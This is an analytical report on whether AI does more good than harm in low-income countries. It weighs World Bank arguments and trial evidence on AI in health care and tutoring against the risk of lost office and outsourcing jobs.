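# Does AI do more good than harm in low-income countries? Gains in health, schooling and farming weighed against lost jobs

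## The argument and the countries it concerns

Artificial intelligence (AI) can give people in poor countries advice that would otherwise have to come from a doctor, teacher or farm adviser, but it can also do office work that people there are now paid to do. Economists and development institutions disagree about which effect will be larger in the countries with the lowest incomes. Optimists argue that these countries stand to gain a good deal because they have so few specialists, and to lose little because they have so few office workers. Critics respond that these countries can also lose through trade, or because new jobs are never created, and that the gains depend on electricity, phones and medicines that many places lack.

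Reduced to its steps, the optimistic argument runs as follows:

1. Expert services are scarce in poor countries, which have too few doctors, teachers and farm advisers and need years to train more.
2. AI tools can supply part of that expertise at low cost.
3. Few people in these countries hold jobs that AI can do in a worker's place.
4. So the gains from better services will exceed the losses from vanished jobs.

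The claims about scarcity, tools and jobs can be tested against evidence for each country and service, but they are not enough to establish the conclusion. Scarcity leaves room for improvement but doesn't guarantee it. Having few vulnerable jobs today limits a country's direct domestic losses, but the country may have been expecting to create more of those jobs over the next decade. Weighing the gains against the losses is a separate problem, because a child learning to read and a clerk losing a salary are not measured in the same units.

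### Who makes the argument, and who objects

The fullest version of this argument is the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), which appeared in August and covers the 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries. In the foreword, Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, writes that developing economies generally have "more to gain—and less to fear" from AI than richer ones. In a press release for the launch, the World Bank (2026) quoted him as saying, "AI has thrown developing economies a lifeline, and they should seize it." His reasons follow the steps above. Poorer economies still depend on farms and very small firms, so AI is more likely to help their workers than to replace them. The Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, against 14.2% in high-income ones. A text message or voice call can also bring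 advice to people who rarely see a specialist.

Gill's sentence compares poor countries with rich ones, not the gains and losses within a poor country. A poor country could face less risk from AI than Germany and still lose more than it gains, or benefit less than Germany and still gain much more than it loses. People often confuse the two comparisons in public debate, but only the second can settle whether AI does more good than harm in a poor country.

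Gill also argues from history. Britain, he writes, was roughly four times as rich per person as India when the Industrial Revolution began, and ten times as rich by the end of the twentieth century. He takes this as a warning against standing aside from a new technology. The comparison is a reason to act quickly, but it doesn't show that AI will benefit the countries that do.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had put forward a more conditional version in a 2020 essay for Project Syndicate, two years before ChatGPT. He drew on the idea of "inappropriate technology", which economists discussed in the 1970s and 1980s. Firms in rich countries develop methods that use a lot of capital and little labour, which may be of little use where labour is plentiful and capital scarce. Acemoglu saw AI as a classic case, because a few American and Chinese companies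 were steering research towards automating tasks, while cheap labour remained the main advantage of most developing countries in trade. Yet he thought AI could improve schooling and health care, and bring information and training to farmers and small producers, if governments and researchers redirected it towards helping workers. His model was the Green Revolution of the 1950s and 1960s, when scientists, many of them from developing countries, bred high-yield crops to suit local climates.

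Gill and Acemoglu largely agree on where the benefits lie, but Acemoglu wants companies to invent different things first, whereas Gill thinks countries can adapt what already exists. Part of this difference comes from when they wrote. By 2026 a programmer in Nairobi could download an open AI model, one that its developer lets others copy and modify, and fit it to a local language at a tiny fraction of the cost of building one. The World Bank treats such adaptation as the main opportunity for poorer countries. The option to adapt models weakens Acemoglu's worry that technology from companies in rich countries will not fit elsewhere, but it doesn't address his other worry, that these companies also sell tools to replace the workers whose low wages attract foreign customers.

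Critics of the argument attack different steps.

- **Trade.** A country can lose the office work it does for foreign firms even if AI replaces hardly anyone who serves customers at home, and Gill himself names call centres and entry-level software jobs as under threat.
- **Access.** The think tank behind the Center for Global Development's *AI for Global Development* expects AI to be able to improve literacy, infant mortality and incomes, but warns that this "isn't automatic", because AI use varies sharply with income both between and within countries.
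- **Growth.** Better advice may do little for the wider economy, and the World Bank expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones if present patterns of work and adoption continue.
- **Timing.** A bank in New York can let a call-centre contract lapse within months, whereas wiring a rural clinic and training its staff takes years, so the losses may come well before the gains.

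### Which countries count as low-income

The sources in this debate use the word "poor" loosely, for countries that differ widely. The usual standard is the World Bank's four income groups. As the Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) explains, it ranks countries by gross national income (GNI) per person, the income that a country's residents and businesses earn at home and abroad, divided by the population. The Bank converts this into dollars by a method that smooths out short swings in exchange rates, adjusts the boundaries between groups for inflation, and publishes new groups every 1 July. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) lists the boundaries in force until the end of June 2027, and the table shows them with some examples.

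| Income group | GNI per person in 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income | $1,175 or less | Burkina Faso, Chad, Rwanda |
| Lower-middle-income | $1,176 to $4,635 | India, Kenya, Nigeria |
| Upper-middle-income | $4,636 to $14,375 | The Philippines, Viet Nam |
| High-income | More than $14,375 | Germany, United States |

India and the Philippines, the two countries that come up most often in arguments about lost office work, are not low-income countries. The Free Press Journal reported India's income per person as $2,760, more than twice the low-income ceiling. The Philippines moved from the lower-middle-income group to the upper-middle-income group in July 2026. Viet Nam News reported Philippine income per person as $4,850 in 2025, up from $4,470 a year earlier and $214 above the upper-middle-income threshold. Ang (2026), in *The World Bank has elevated Vietnam and the Philippines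 to upper-middle-income status*, quoted the view that Vietnam and the Philippines now face "a far more demanding phase of development".

A country can change income group with very little change in living conditions. Togo rose out of the low-income group in the same update, and the World Bank attributes the move chiefly to a census that cut the estimate of Togo's population by 11.7%. Dividing the same national income among fewer people raised the average, but gave no household more to spend. The low-income group now includes about 24 of the 218 economies the Bank classifies, or 11%, compared with 30% of a shorter list in 1987.

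"Developing countries" is a much wider term that covers all low- and middle-income countries, including China, Brazil and Mexico, and most of the World Bank's headline figures are averages for that whole set. The Bank surveyed firms about AI in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, none of which is a low-income country. The successes that Gill picks out in his foreword come from Bangladesh, India and Ghana, all lower-middle-income countries. Sierra Leone, where teachers have tried an AI assistant, is one of the few low-income countries among the Bank's examples. People who argue about Chad therefore tend to base their hopes on Ghana and their fears on the Philippines, and either country may be a poor guide to what happens in Chad.

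### How people earn their living

The work people do differs between the groups at least as much as their income does. The World Bank finds that in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. Most of these small businesses are farms, shops, or places that provide food and lodging.

Farming accounts for 72% of jobs in Chad and 52% in Burkina Faso, according to a 2025 table for members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation from the data aggregator HistorySaid. The share is 42% in India, 20% in the Philippines and 1% in Germany in its tables for the BRICS+, ASEAN and OECD countries. Figures from an aggregator call for some caution, but an error of a few points would hardly matter when the differences between countries are this large.

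Most of this work is informal, meaning that workers lack adequate social security, legal protection or safety cover. The United Nations' *Decent work and employment* estimates that 57.8% of workers worldwide were informal in 2024, and nearly nine in ten in sub-Saharan Africa and in the least developed countries. Macao News, citing International Labour Organization figures, gave rates of 90.2% for low-income countries and 83.4% for lower-middle-income ones. It also reported that nearly 68% of workers in low-income countries live in extreme or moderate poverty. Workers this poor may be unable to see even a nearby specialist because they cannot afford the fee or the fare.

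These facts about work support both halves of the optimistic case. A woman who grows maize on her own plot has no employer who could replace her with software, and good advice can improve her decisions about what to plant, when to spray and where to sell. But informal workers are also less protected if AI does take their income. In a country where nine workers in ten have no social insurance, few of them would receive any benefits to replace it.

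Few people in such economies work in offices, but those who do contribute more to the economy than their numbers suggest. In Kenya, information technology, professional services and finance together provided only 2% of jobs, yet the World Bank attributes 19% of the country's growth between 2006 and 2019 to them. These are also the jobs that educated young people hope to get. The number of jobs at risk reflects how many people work in these trades now, but it is a poor measure of what the trades are worth to the economy or how fast they would have grown without AI.

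### What the main terms mean

Generative AI, such as a chatbot, produces text, speech, images or code. Predictive AI uses data to estimate an unknown fact, such as whether an X-ray shows disease, or a future event, such as next week's rainfall. The difference matters when weighing gains against losses, because the tools that forecast the monsoon are often different from the chatbots that worry office workers.

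Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Suppose a clerk divides the week equally among ten tasks, and AI could do or speed up six of them. The job's exposure is 60%, even if the office has no computer. Exposure measures what is technically possible, not whether an employer will buy the software or what will happen to the clerk afterwards. Estimates of jobs at risk usually start from exposure. The World Bank, for instance, treats highly exposed jobs as more likely to be automated and moderately exposed jobs as more likely to be augmented.

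Automation means that AI does a task in place of a worker. Augmentation means that AI helps a worker do the task better or faster. Displacement means that workers lose jobs, or employers never hire them, because AI does the work. Automation does not always lead to displacement. If software drafts a law firm's routine letters, the firm might cut its fees, attract more clients and keep all its staff, or it might hire one fewer trainee next year. In labour economists' models, AI removes labour from some tasks, but lower prices raise demand and new tasks appear, so employment can rise or fall depending on which effect is larger.

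The same software can augment work in one place and automate it in another, depending on who did the task before. The World Bank illustrates this with two examples from about 2023. In Kenya, researchers set up a chatbot that answered maize farmers' questions about planting, pests and soil over WhatsApp. It gave them advice that had been hard to get from extension officers, the government's farm advisers, who visited only occasionally. At an outsourcing firm in India, the same technology was taking over tasks that customer service representatives were paid to do: looking up accounts, taking callers through standard fixes and supplying scripted answers. The Bank does not say whether the farmers harvested more maize or how many of the representatives lost their jobs, so the examples do not show how large either effect was.

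Complements are the things an AI tool needs to be useful, such as electricity, a phone, data in the local language, skills, medicines and working institutions. Some tools need more of them than others. A farmer can reach a voice service from the most basic phone, but software that reads chest X-rays requires an X-ray machine, power and somebody to treat the disease it finds. The World Bank writes that whether AI ultimately does more good than harm will depend on how quickly countries put the complements in place. It adds that harmful uses can spread before then. For example, a fraudster can imitate a relative's voice over the phone even where clinics are poorly stocked.

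### Why scarcity raises a tool's value

The belief that AI helps most where experts are fewest rests on its ability to do part of an expert's job. The World Bank describes an occupation as a bundle of tasks. Physicians take almost a decade to train, but AI can take on some of their tasks. With an AI tool, a junior farm adviser may be able to identify a pest or interpret a soil reading, which used to require an agronomist, and the agronomist can turn to harder problems. AI sometimes handles so much of the expert work that people with less training can enter the occupation. In other cases it only makes existing staff faster, as when a teacher spends less time on marking.

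All of these add to the supply of a skill whose shortage limits other work. Development economists write about "weak links", the idea that the scarcest input limits what an economy can produce, so a technology brings the largest gains when it strengthens that input. A country short of electricity gains more from a new source of power than a country with plenty, and the Bank applies the same reasoning to expertise. It acknowledges that these routes come from economic theory and that causal evidence for each is still developing.

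The benefit of an AI health tool is the difference between the care patients receive with it and the care they would have received without it, and the tool's accuracy affects only the first.

How much an AI tool helps depends on the care already available. Suppose a tool recommends the right treatment in 80 of every 100 cases. In a city hospital where the specialist is right in 90, it adds nothing, and if the specialist always followed its advice, ten more patients in every 100 would get the wrong treatment. In a rural clinic where the health worker is right in 60, following its advice would give 20 more patients in every 100 the right treatment.

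A correct decision does not cure anybody, however. Suppose that the rural clinic has the necessary medicine in stock only half the time. Of the 20 additional patients whom the health worker now assesses correctly, just 10 receive the treatment. In symbols, if *t* is the number of correct decisions per 100 with the tool, *b* the number without it, and *s* the share of cases in which the medicine is available, then

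gain per 100 patients = *s* × (*t* − *b*),

which here comes to 0.5 × (80 − 60) = 10.

The example simplifies by assuming that the health worker always follows the tool. If she ignored it in half of her cases, chosen at random, she would be right in 70, and the gain would drop from 10 treated patients to 5. The example also assumes that the specialist cannot tell when the tool is right and she is wrong. If she could, and if the tool made mistakes on different patients than she did, even a less accurate tool might catch a few of her errors. Finally, the example counts all errors equally, although missing a child's pneumonia is far worse than prescribing unnecessary tablets.

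The tool's benefit also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a printed checklist, costing almost nothing, would raise the health worker's correct decisions from 60 to 70. Compared with the checklist, the tool adds 10 correct decisions rather than 20, and only 5 of those lead to treatment. Such low-tech alternatives are easy to overlook when AI is compared only with the status quo.

The formula also shows a tension in the optimistic argument. A scarcity of experts makes *t* − *b* large, but the conditions that cause it often make *s* small. In a village with no clinic, for example, people might buy remedies from a shopkeeper who picks the right one in 30 of 100 cases. The same tool on a villager's phone could add 50 correct decisions, far more than in the rural clinic. But if the shop has the right medicine one time in five, only 10 of those decisions lead to treatment, the same number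 as in the clinic with its half-empty shelves. The neediest place does not necessarily gain the most, and a trial that compares a tool with hospital specialists cannot show how much it would help either the clinic or the village.

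## Health care: what AI tools have done for patients and clinicians

The World Bank reports that low-income countries have about one radiologist per million people, while high-income countries have 104. J-PAL's *AI for social good*, an overview by a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, estimates that the world will be short of up to 11 million health workers by 2030. More than 8 million people in low- and middle-income countries die each year of treatable conditions, and J-PAL attributes 60% of these deaths to poor-quality care. AI could therefore help by reaching people who never see a specialist and by correcting health workers' mistakes.

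Developers have built tools for three main uses.

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for disease | An X-ray, a photograph of the eye or a recording of a cough | A score, or a decision to refer or clear the patient | A confirming test or examination, then treatment |
| Advising a clinician | The clinician's notes on symptoms, tests and planned treatment | Warnings and suggestions | The clinician corrects a mistake, and the patient gets the right medicine and takes it |
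| Answering patients by phone | A question | Advice, or a transfer to a trained person | The patient acts on the advice, and a clinic provides any care she needs |

Many trials stop measuring before the steps in the last column happen. More screenings or fewer mistakes in a clinician's notes are reasons to expect better health, but researchers have to follow the patients to find out whether their health improved.

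### Screening images and sounds for disease

Tuberculosis screening is among the most mature uses of AI in health care. A technician takes a chest X-ray, and software trained on earlier X-rays scores how strongly the image suggests the disease. People who score above a threshold give a sputum sample for a laboratory test, and those who test positive start months of antibiotics. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended such software in 2021 as an alternative to human readers, with caveats about cost and infrastructure.

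The threshold affects the cost of screening because most people screened are healthy. Suppose 10 of 1,000 villagers have tuberculosis, and the software flags 90% of sick people (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of healthy people (its specificity). It flags 9 of the 10 sick villagers but also 198 of the 990 healthy ones, so the clinic must pay for 207 sputum tests to find 9 cases. A higher threshold would mean fewer tests but more missed patients.

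Screening with AI-read X-rays brought tuberculosis treatment forward by days in Malawi, a low-income country. The trial in *Computer aided X ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing* (2021) randomly assigned adults who came to a clinic with a cough to usual care, an HIV test, or an HIV test plus an AI-read X-ray, with a sputum test for those who scored above 45. The median time to tuberculosis treatment was 11 days with usual care, 6 days with HIV testing and 1 day with both HIV testing and X-rays. Because the X-ray group also had HIV tests, the fall from 6 days to 1 is the fairer measure of what X-ray screening added, though it reflects the combined effect of the machine, software and sputum test. The researchers judged HIV testing likely to be cost-effective over the 56 days of follow-up, but not the X-rays. That is a short time in which to measure the benefits of stopping an infectious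 disease, so X-ray screening might prove cost-effective in a longer study.

Costs also depend on what a clinic already has. The World Bank compares two assessments. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, the government compared Qure.ai's qXR software with radiologists reading X-rays at clinics and found the software more accurate and cheaper. In Nigeria, where health teams brought portable X-ray machines to lung-health camps, the machines and software licences were major expenses. Adding AI screening to symptom questions found only eight more cases and raised costs significantly.

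Asking about symptoms misses people with tuberculosis who have none. In a study led by the Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute in Lesotho and South Africa, researchers screened adults in their communities and found cases among people without typical symptoms (*AI-powered X-ray screening proves to be an effective and economical tool*, Swiss TPH, 2026). They compared AI-read X-rays alone with AI-read X-rays plus a blood test for people with certain scores. Because both methods used the software, the comparison cannot show how much AI screening improves a community's health compared with no screening.

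Software that scores the sound of a cough would avoid the expense of an X-ray machine, because a phone can make the recording. However, it has less backing than X-ray software, since WHO's 2021 recommendation covers X-rays but not coughs. A suspicious cough would also still need a sputum test.

Eye screening works in a similar way. Diabetes can damage the retina, at the back of the eye, and cause blindness. A health worker photographs the retina, and the software reports disease, no disease or an unreadable image. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) tested this at an eye clinic with three specialists in Bangladesh. All 993 participants had diabetes and took the AI examination, but the researchers randomly chose the days on which its result counted. On 51 days, patients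 the software cleared went home without seeing a specialist, while on the other 54 days everyone saw one.

With the software, completed visits by patients with diabetes rose 40%, from 1.14 to 1.59 per specialist hour. By the trial's totals, specialists saw about 1.12 of these patients an hour with or without the software, so the gain came from the 331 visits that the software completed alone. There is no sign that the clinic treated more eye disease. Specialists scheduled 0.61 eye treatments per day with the software and 0.70 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The software also missed about 6% of the patients in whom human graders saw disease, and those it wrongly cleared would have gone home without a specialist's opinion.

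Quick results may also help patients follow up on referrals. The World Bank reports that in Rwanda, immediate AI grading of retinal photographs increased patients' adherence to referrals by 30.1% compared with delayed grading by people.

Poor photographs can undo these advantages. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google reported in 2020 that a Google eye-screening tool rejected more than 20% of the images nurses took in Thai clinics as too poor to grade. Those patients had made the trip but got no answer. In the Bangladeshi trial, only 3% of patients (34 of 993) had unreadable images. The rejection rate evidently varies a good deal with the setting and the tool, so a clinic cannot infer it from the software's accuracy on good photographs.

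Subsidies for malaria drugs tend to encourage people without malaria to take them. A programme in Kenya used software to check photographs of malaria tests in drug shops and pharmacies, so that it could direct its incentives to people who were infected. According to the World Bank, more customers took the test and the cost of treatment per infected person fell.

### Advising a clinician during a visit

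In much of Africa, patients are examined by someone who is not a doctor. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care.

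Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult to check its clinical officers' work. Whenever an officer finishes a part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis, the tool sends the notes and a summary of treatment guidelines to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. A green tick means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer may open or ignore. A red alert appears in a pop-up window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though she can keep her original decision.

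*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics in early 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of the clinicians in each clinic. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had it then rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms, among clinicians with the tool. The published figures imply that the raters still saw a treatment error in about 49% of visits with AI Consult, compared with about 57% without it.

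With the software alone, treatment errors were only 4% lower in the first month, a difference that could be due to chance. Managers then coached clinicians, told them how often they left red alerts unresolved, and praised those who used the tool well. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%.

Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not have it. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda had answers for fewer than 40% of patients. OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse it and selected the physicians who rated the records.

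A later randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues, published in June 2026, measured what happened to patients. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at Penda between April and July 2025. A panel of experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult, and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not.

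These raw percentages slightly favour working without the tool, but the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, for example, 329 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 24 saw one without it. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients. The uncertainty range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to 1 more, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a small one. At an average of four cents per patient, each prevented failure would cost $8 in language model fees. That would be a bargain if the estimate were right, but the true effect could be zero.

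Several circumstances at Penda may have kept the benefit small:

- Penda already had high standards. In 2019 and 2020 it had introduced reminders that followed fixed rules and used no AI. Together with other improvements, they raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to more than 90% within a year. A clinic without such a system would have more mistakes to correct, and could also try the simpler system first.
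- Officers often set good advice aside. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. In 72% of cases, the experts considered the officer's choice to follow or not follow the advice unjustified.
- Patients at primary clinics usually recover from common infections within two weeks, which leaves few treatment failures for any tool to prevent.

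A two-week average can also hide a rare but serious case. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinical officer named Njeri, who credited AI Consult with helping her detect a heart defect in an infant. She said she would have sent the child home on any other day. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often the tool helps.

In the same trial, experts who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers with AI Consult more favourably, but antibiotic prescribing for patients with fever did not change measurably. Average spending on antibiotics across all patients fell by about 15 cents, more than the four cents spent on the model, though that comparison leaves out the cost of the electronic record system and the staff needed to run it.

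A Nigerian study, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), gives reason for caution about quality ratings based on written notes. It took place at two private clinics in the city of Kano with 21 community health extension workers, who hold three-year diplomas and are often the main health care providers in rural areas. For each of 660 patients, a health worker wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. The physician later rated the original and revised plans for 491 of the patients, without knowing which was which.

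The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The raters at Penda also saw only records, so part of the fall in errors there may reflect fuller notes rather than better decisions.

The Nigerian tool also led health workers to order unnecessary laboratory tests, even though its designers had instructed it to avoid excessive testing. With its advice, health workers dropped some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but added tests for urinary infection and anaemia that came back negative. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions. Where patients pay for their own tests, the added tests can use up money they need for medicine.

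Part of the problem was that the model had only the health worker's notes, so it could not account for symptoms she had not asked about. Its advice improved when the researchers gave it the symptoms that the physicians had recorded, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. The health workers accepted about a third of the model's suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physicians'.

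This weakens the hope that AI will help most where staff have the least training. The tool depends on the questions these staff ask and the notes they take, so it may also be less accurate when they use it. The Nigerian study could not measure any effect on patients' health, because the health workers' plans never determined treatment.

Research in Rwanda, another low-income country, shows that language models can do much better on written questions than in a clinic. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) found that every model tested gave better answers than local clinicians, at less than a five-hundredth of the cost per answer. There was less to gain during real visits. *Updated mapping of AI in CHW programs*, Miller's survey of AI in community health work, describes a Rwandan trial by the non-profit PATH in which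 health workers already made the right referral decision 97.9% of the time and no model did better. Recording consultations is also difficult, and nearly a quarter of the recordings in a Rwandan study described by the World Bank were inaudible or incomplete. The Bank concludes that language models for frontline health workers are "not yet a priority".

### Answering patients by phone

PROMPTS, a free text-message service from the Kenyan non-profit Jacaranda Health, supports women through pregnancy and the months after birth. It sends them reminders and advice timed to their stage of pregnancy. Women can also text questions to a helpdesk, where software sorts them by subject and urgency. The software answers about 86% of messages and passes the rest to trained staff, who reply to the most urgent within a minute.

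Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, tested the platform at 40 health facilities in eight counties. They invited women to join at a randomly chosen group of these facilities, and interviewed study participants by phone before and after birth. The study enrolled 6,139 women. About 85% of those at the chosen facilities reported receiving messages, compared with 9% at the others.

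The researchers combined the women's answers into six scores. Five of them, including knowledge, preparation for birth and newborn care, improved by 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. A gain of 0.08 would move a woman from the middle of the group to above about 53% of it. The share of women who had the recommended number of check-ups after birth rose by 7 percentage points, from 41%. The service cost 74 cents per woman for her whole time on it, so even these modest effects could be good value.

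The service did not significantly improve the score for seeking care when danger signs appeared, such as heavy bleeding or a newborn's fever, although that is one of its main aims. The results also rely on what women told interviewers, and the trial was too small to detect effects on illness or death.

Much of PROMPTS does not use AI. Women received roughly 10 to 40 scheduled messages a month during pregnancy, which ordinary software can send. AI sorted and answered the questions that women texted to the helpdesk. The trial compared the complete service with no invitation to join it, so it cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of the scheduled messages. The 86% figure counts only helpdesk messages, so it is not AI's share of the benefit. The trial is better evidence for text messages than for AI, though automatic replies may make a round-the-clock helpdesk affordable for millions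 of women. The trial's interviews ended in August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so the results are weak evidence about today's chatbots.

Researchers have often tested newer chatbots' answers rather than the effects of those answers. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*, Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) gave two open models extra training on Nigerian questions and answers, more than 36,000 about maternal health and 9,000 about vaccination. They then asked two Nigerian physicians to rate replies to 200 questions. They concluded that such training can improve a model when clinicians prepare the data carefully, and make it worse when the data are poor.

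The World Bank cites evidence that chatbots that give information about vaccines can increase vaccination, and that one in Mexico improved users' mental health by guiding them through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. However, Mexico is an upper-middle-income country, and exercises that people can do alone depend less on a clinic than care for a difficult birth does.

GeekWire's *PATH launches landmark AI study in Africa* describes a free hotline in Nigeria that gives AI-generated answers to health workers without internet access. PATH planned to study it over 3,000 patient visits. Bilal Mateen of PATH warned that such tools do not always lower costs, because a health worker who detects more illness will also order more tests and treatment.

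### What the research has measured

The World Bank reports that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure effects on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The figure comes from a review by Sautmann and Weinert, who used an AI model to help screen more than 280,000 papers in March 2026. They found 9,762 studies of health services that used AI. Only 57 of these tested a tool for frontline care with the intended health workers and real patients' data in a poor country or another low-resource setting. Of the 57, 17 measured the tool's causal effect on patients' health or on the amount, quality or cost of care.

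Seventeen out of 9,762 is 0.2%, but the World Bank's wording makes the gap sound wider than the review shows. The 17 would not include even a rigorous trial in a well-equipped American hospital, so the count reflects how little research can guide a health ministry in a poor country, not how little exists worldwide. Among the 57 most relevant studies, 30% measured such effects.

Only a very large trial could show whether a general AI tool saves lives. The 2025 trial at Penda recorded 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths among more than 9,000 patients, and independent reviewers linked none of them to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

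## Schooling: what AI tutors and teacher assistants have done for learning

About 70% of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries cannot read and understand a text suited to their age, according to a World Bank estimate cited in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025). AI could help by teaching these children directly or by supporting their teachers.

A tutoring program sets a pupil a question, reads her answer and offers a hint or an explanation if she is wrong. It can keep a twelve-year-old on fractions until she understands them while her classmates move on to algebra, which a teacher with forty pupils can rarely do. Schools can get the same benefit without AI by grouping children by what they can already do instead of by age, an approach called Teaching at the Right Level. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues,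 2024) cites research that found a gain of 0.28 standard deviations (SD) from this approach.

An AI assistant for teachers helps students less directly than an AI tutor does. It may explain a topic the teacher is unsure of, or draft exercises and lesson plans. One teacher's question can benefit a whole class, but only if the answer improves the lesson or frees time that she then spends teaching.

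Test scores show what pupils have learned only if they take the test without AI. Suppose a girl gets nine sums out of ten right with a chatbot, and four the next day without it. Nine is her assisted score, which measures what she can do with the software, and four is her unassisted score, which measures what she has learned. An office worker who always has AI may care mostly about the assisted score. The unassisted score matters more for a schoolgirl, because she has to sit exams without the chatbot and needs to notice when it is wrong. Studies that mix the two kinds of score are hard to interpret. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled ten studies of programming students and found an average gain of 0.14 SD, which could be due to chance. The results depended heavily on whether students still had AI during the test.

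### Three trials of AI tutors in West Africa

| Trial | What pupils with AI did | What the comparison pupils did | Gain from the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana, 2023 | Two 30-minute maths sessions a week in study hall | Study hall without the tutor | 0.36 SD in maths |
| Edo State, Nigeria, 2024 | Twelve 90-minute English sessions after school | No extra sessions | 0.24 SD in English |
| Sierra Leone, 2025 | Used AI in about half of their maths lessons for eight weeks | Ordinary maths lessons of the same length | 0.26 SD in maths |

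The Ghanaian pupils used Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp built by the school network Rising Academies. It has more than 500 short lessons, each with practice questions. Pupils who struggle get a hint and then a worked solution, and language models let them type answers and questions in their own words. Henkel and colleagues tested pupils in February and August. Out of 35 questions, pupils with Rori answered an average of 5.13 more correctly in the second test, compared with 2.12 more for the others. Rori could cost as little as $5 per pupil a year to run.

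Extra maths practice could explain much of this gain. Pupils in the comparison schools had the same study hall but no set maths programme for it, so the Rori group may have done up to an hour more maths each week. A third group that spent that hour on a printed exercise book would have shown how much the software added.

The result is also less certain than it looks. The researchers randomly assigned 11 schools, but calculated the statistical uncertainty as if they had assigned 477 pupils individually. Pupils at the same school share teachers and timetables, so a good year at one or two schools could account for part of the difference. More of the Rori group also missed the second test, about 30% against 20% of the comparison group.

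De Simone and colleagues worked with nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Pupils aged about 15 worked in pairs on shared computers, using Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. Teachers supplied an opening prompt instructing the chatbot to act as a tutor, then walked around the room to keep pupils on task. The researchers chose the participants by lottery from pupils who had volunteered.

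Extra teaching time is an even more obvious explanation here, because the comparison pupils went home. The programme offered 18 extra hours of English, and pupils attended about 13 on average. The trial did not include an after-school class without the chatbot, so it shows that the whole programme helped but not that AI was the reason. An older kind of software had already done about as well. De Simone and colleagues cite an after-school programme in India where software that chose exercises to suit each pupil raised scores by 0.23 SD in Hindi and 0.37 SD in maths over four and a half months. The chatbot's advantage may be that it doesn't need thousands of exercises written in advance.

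Many pupils also missed the final test. Of those offered the programme, 64% took it, compared with 50% of the rest. The researchers checked how far this could have distorted the result and still found a gain. Participants also did 0.21 SD better in their schools' own English exam, which covered more than the programme had taught. The overall gain, on a test that included computers and AI, was 0.31 SD, but it falls to 0.16 SD when one large school is excluded.

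The Sierra Leonean trial best controls for teaching time. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and the organisation Fab AI, covers 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms at 12 schools. Half the classes used Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that responds mostly with leading questions rather than solutions. Both groups had the same number of maths lessons, and their teachers had the same training, so extra teaching cannot explain the gain.

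Other parts of the programme might explain the results. Classes with Gemini also had tablets or computers, and pupils worked in pairs and followed a lesson structure prepared by the teacher. A monitor at each school charged the devices and fixed faults. The LearnLM team itself describes the programme as a combination of teaching methods, teachers' work and AI. A school copying the programme would need a device for every two pupils, an internet connection and technical help, so it would cost far more than the chatbot alone.

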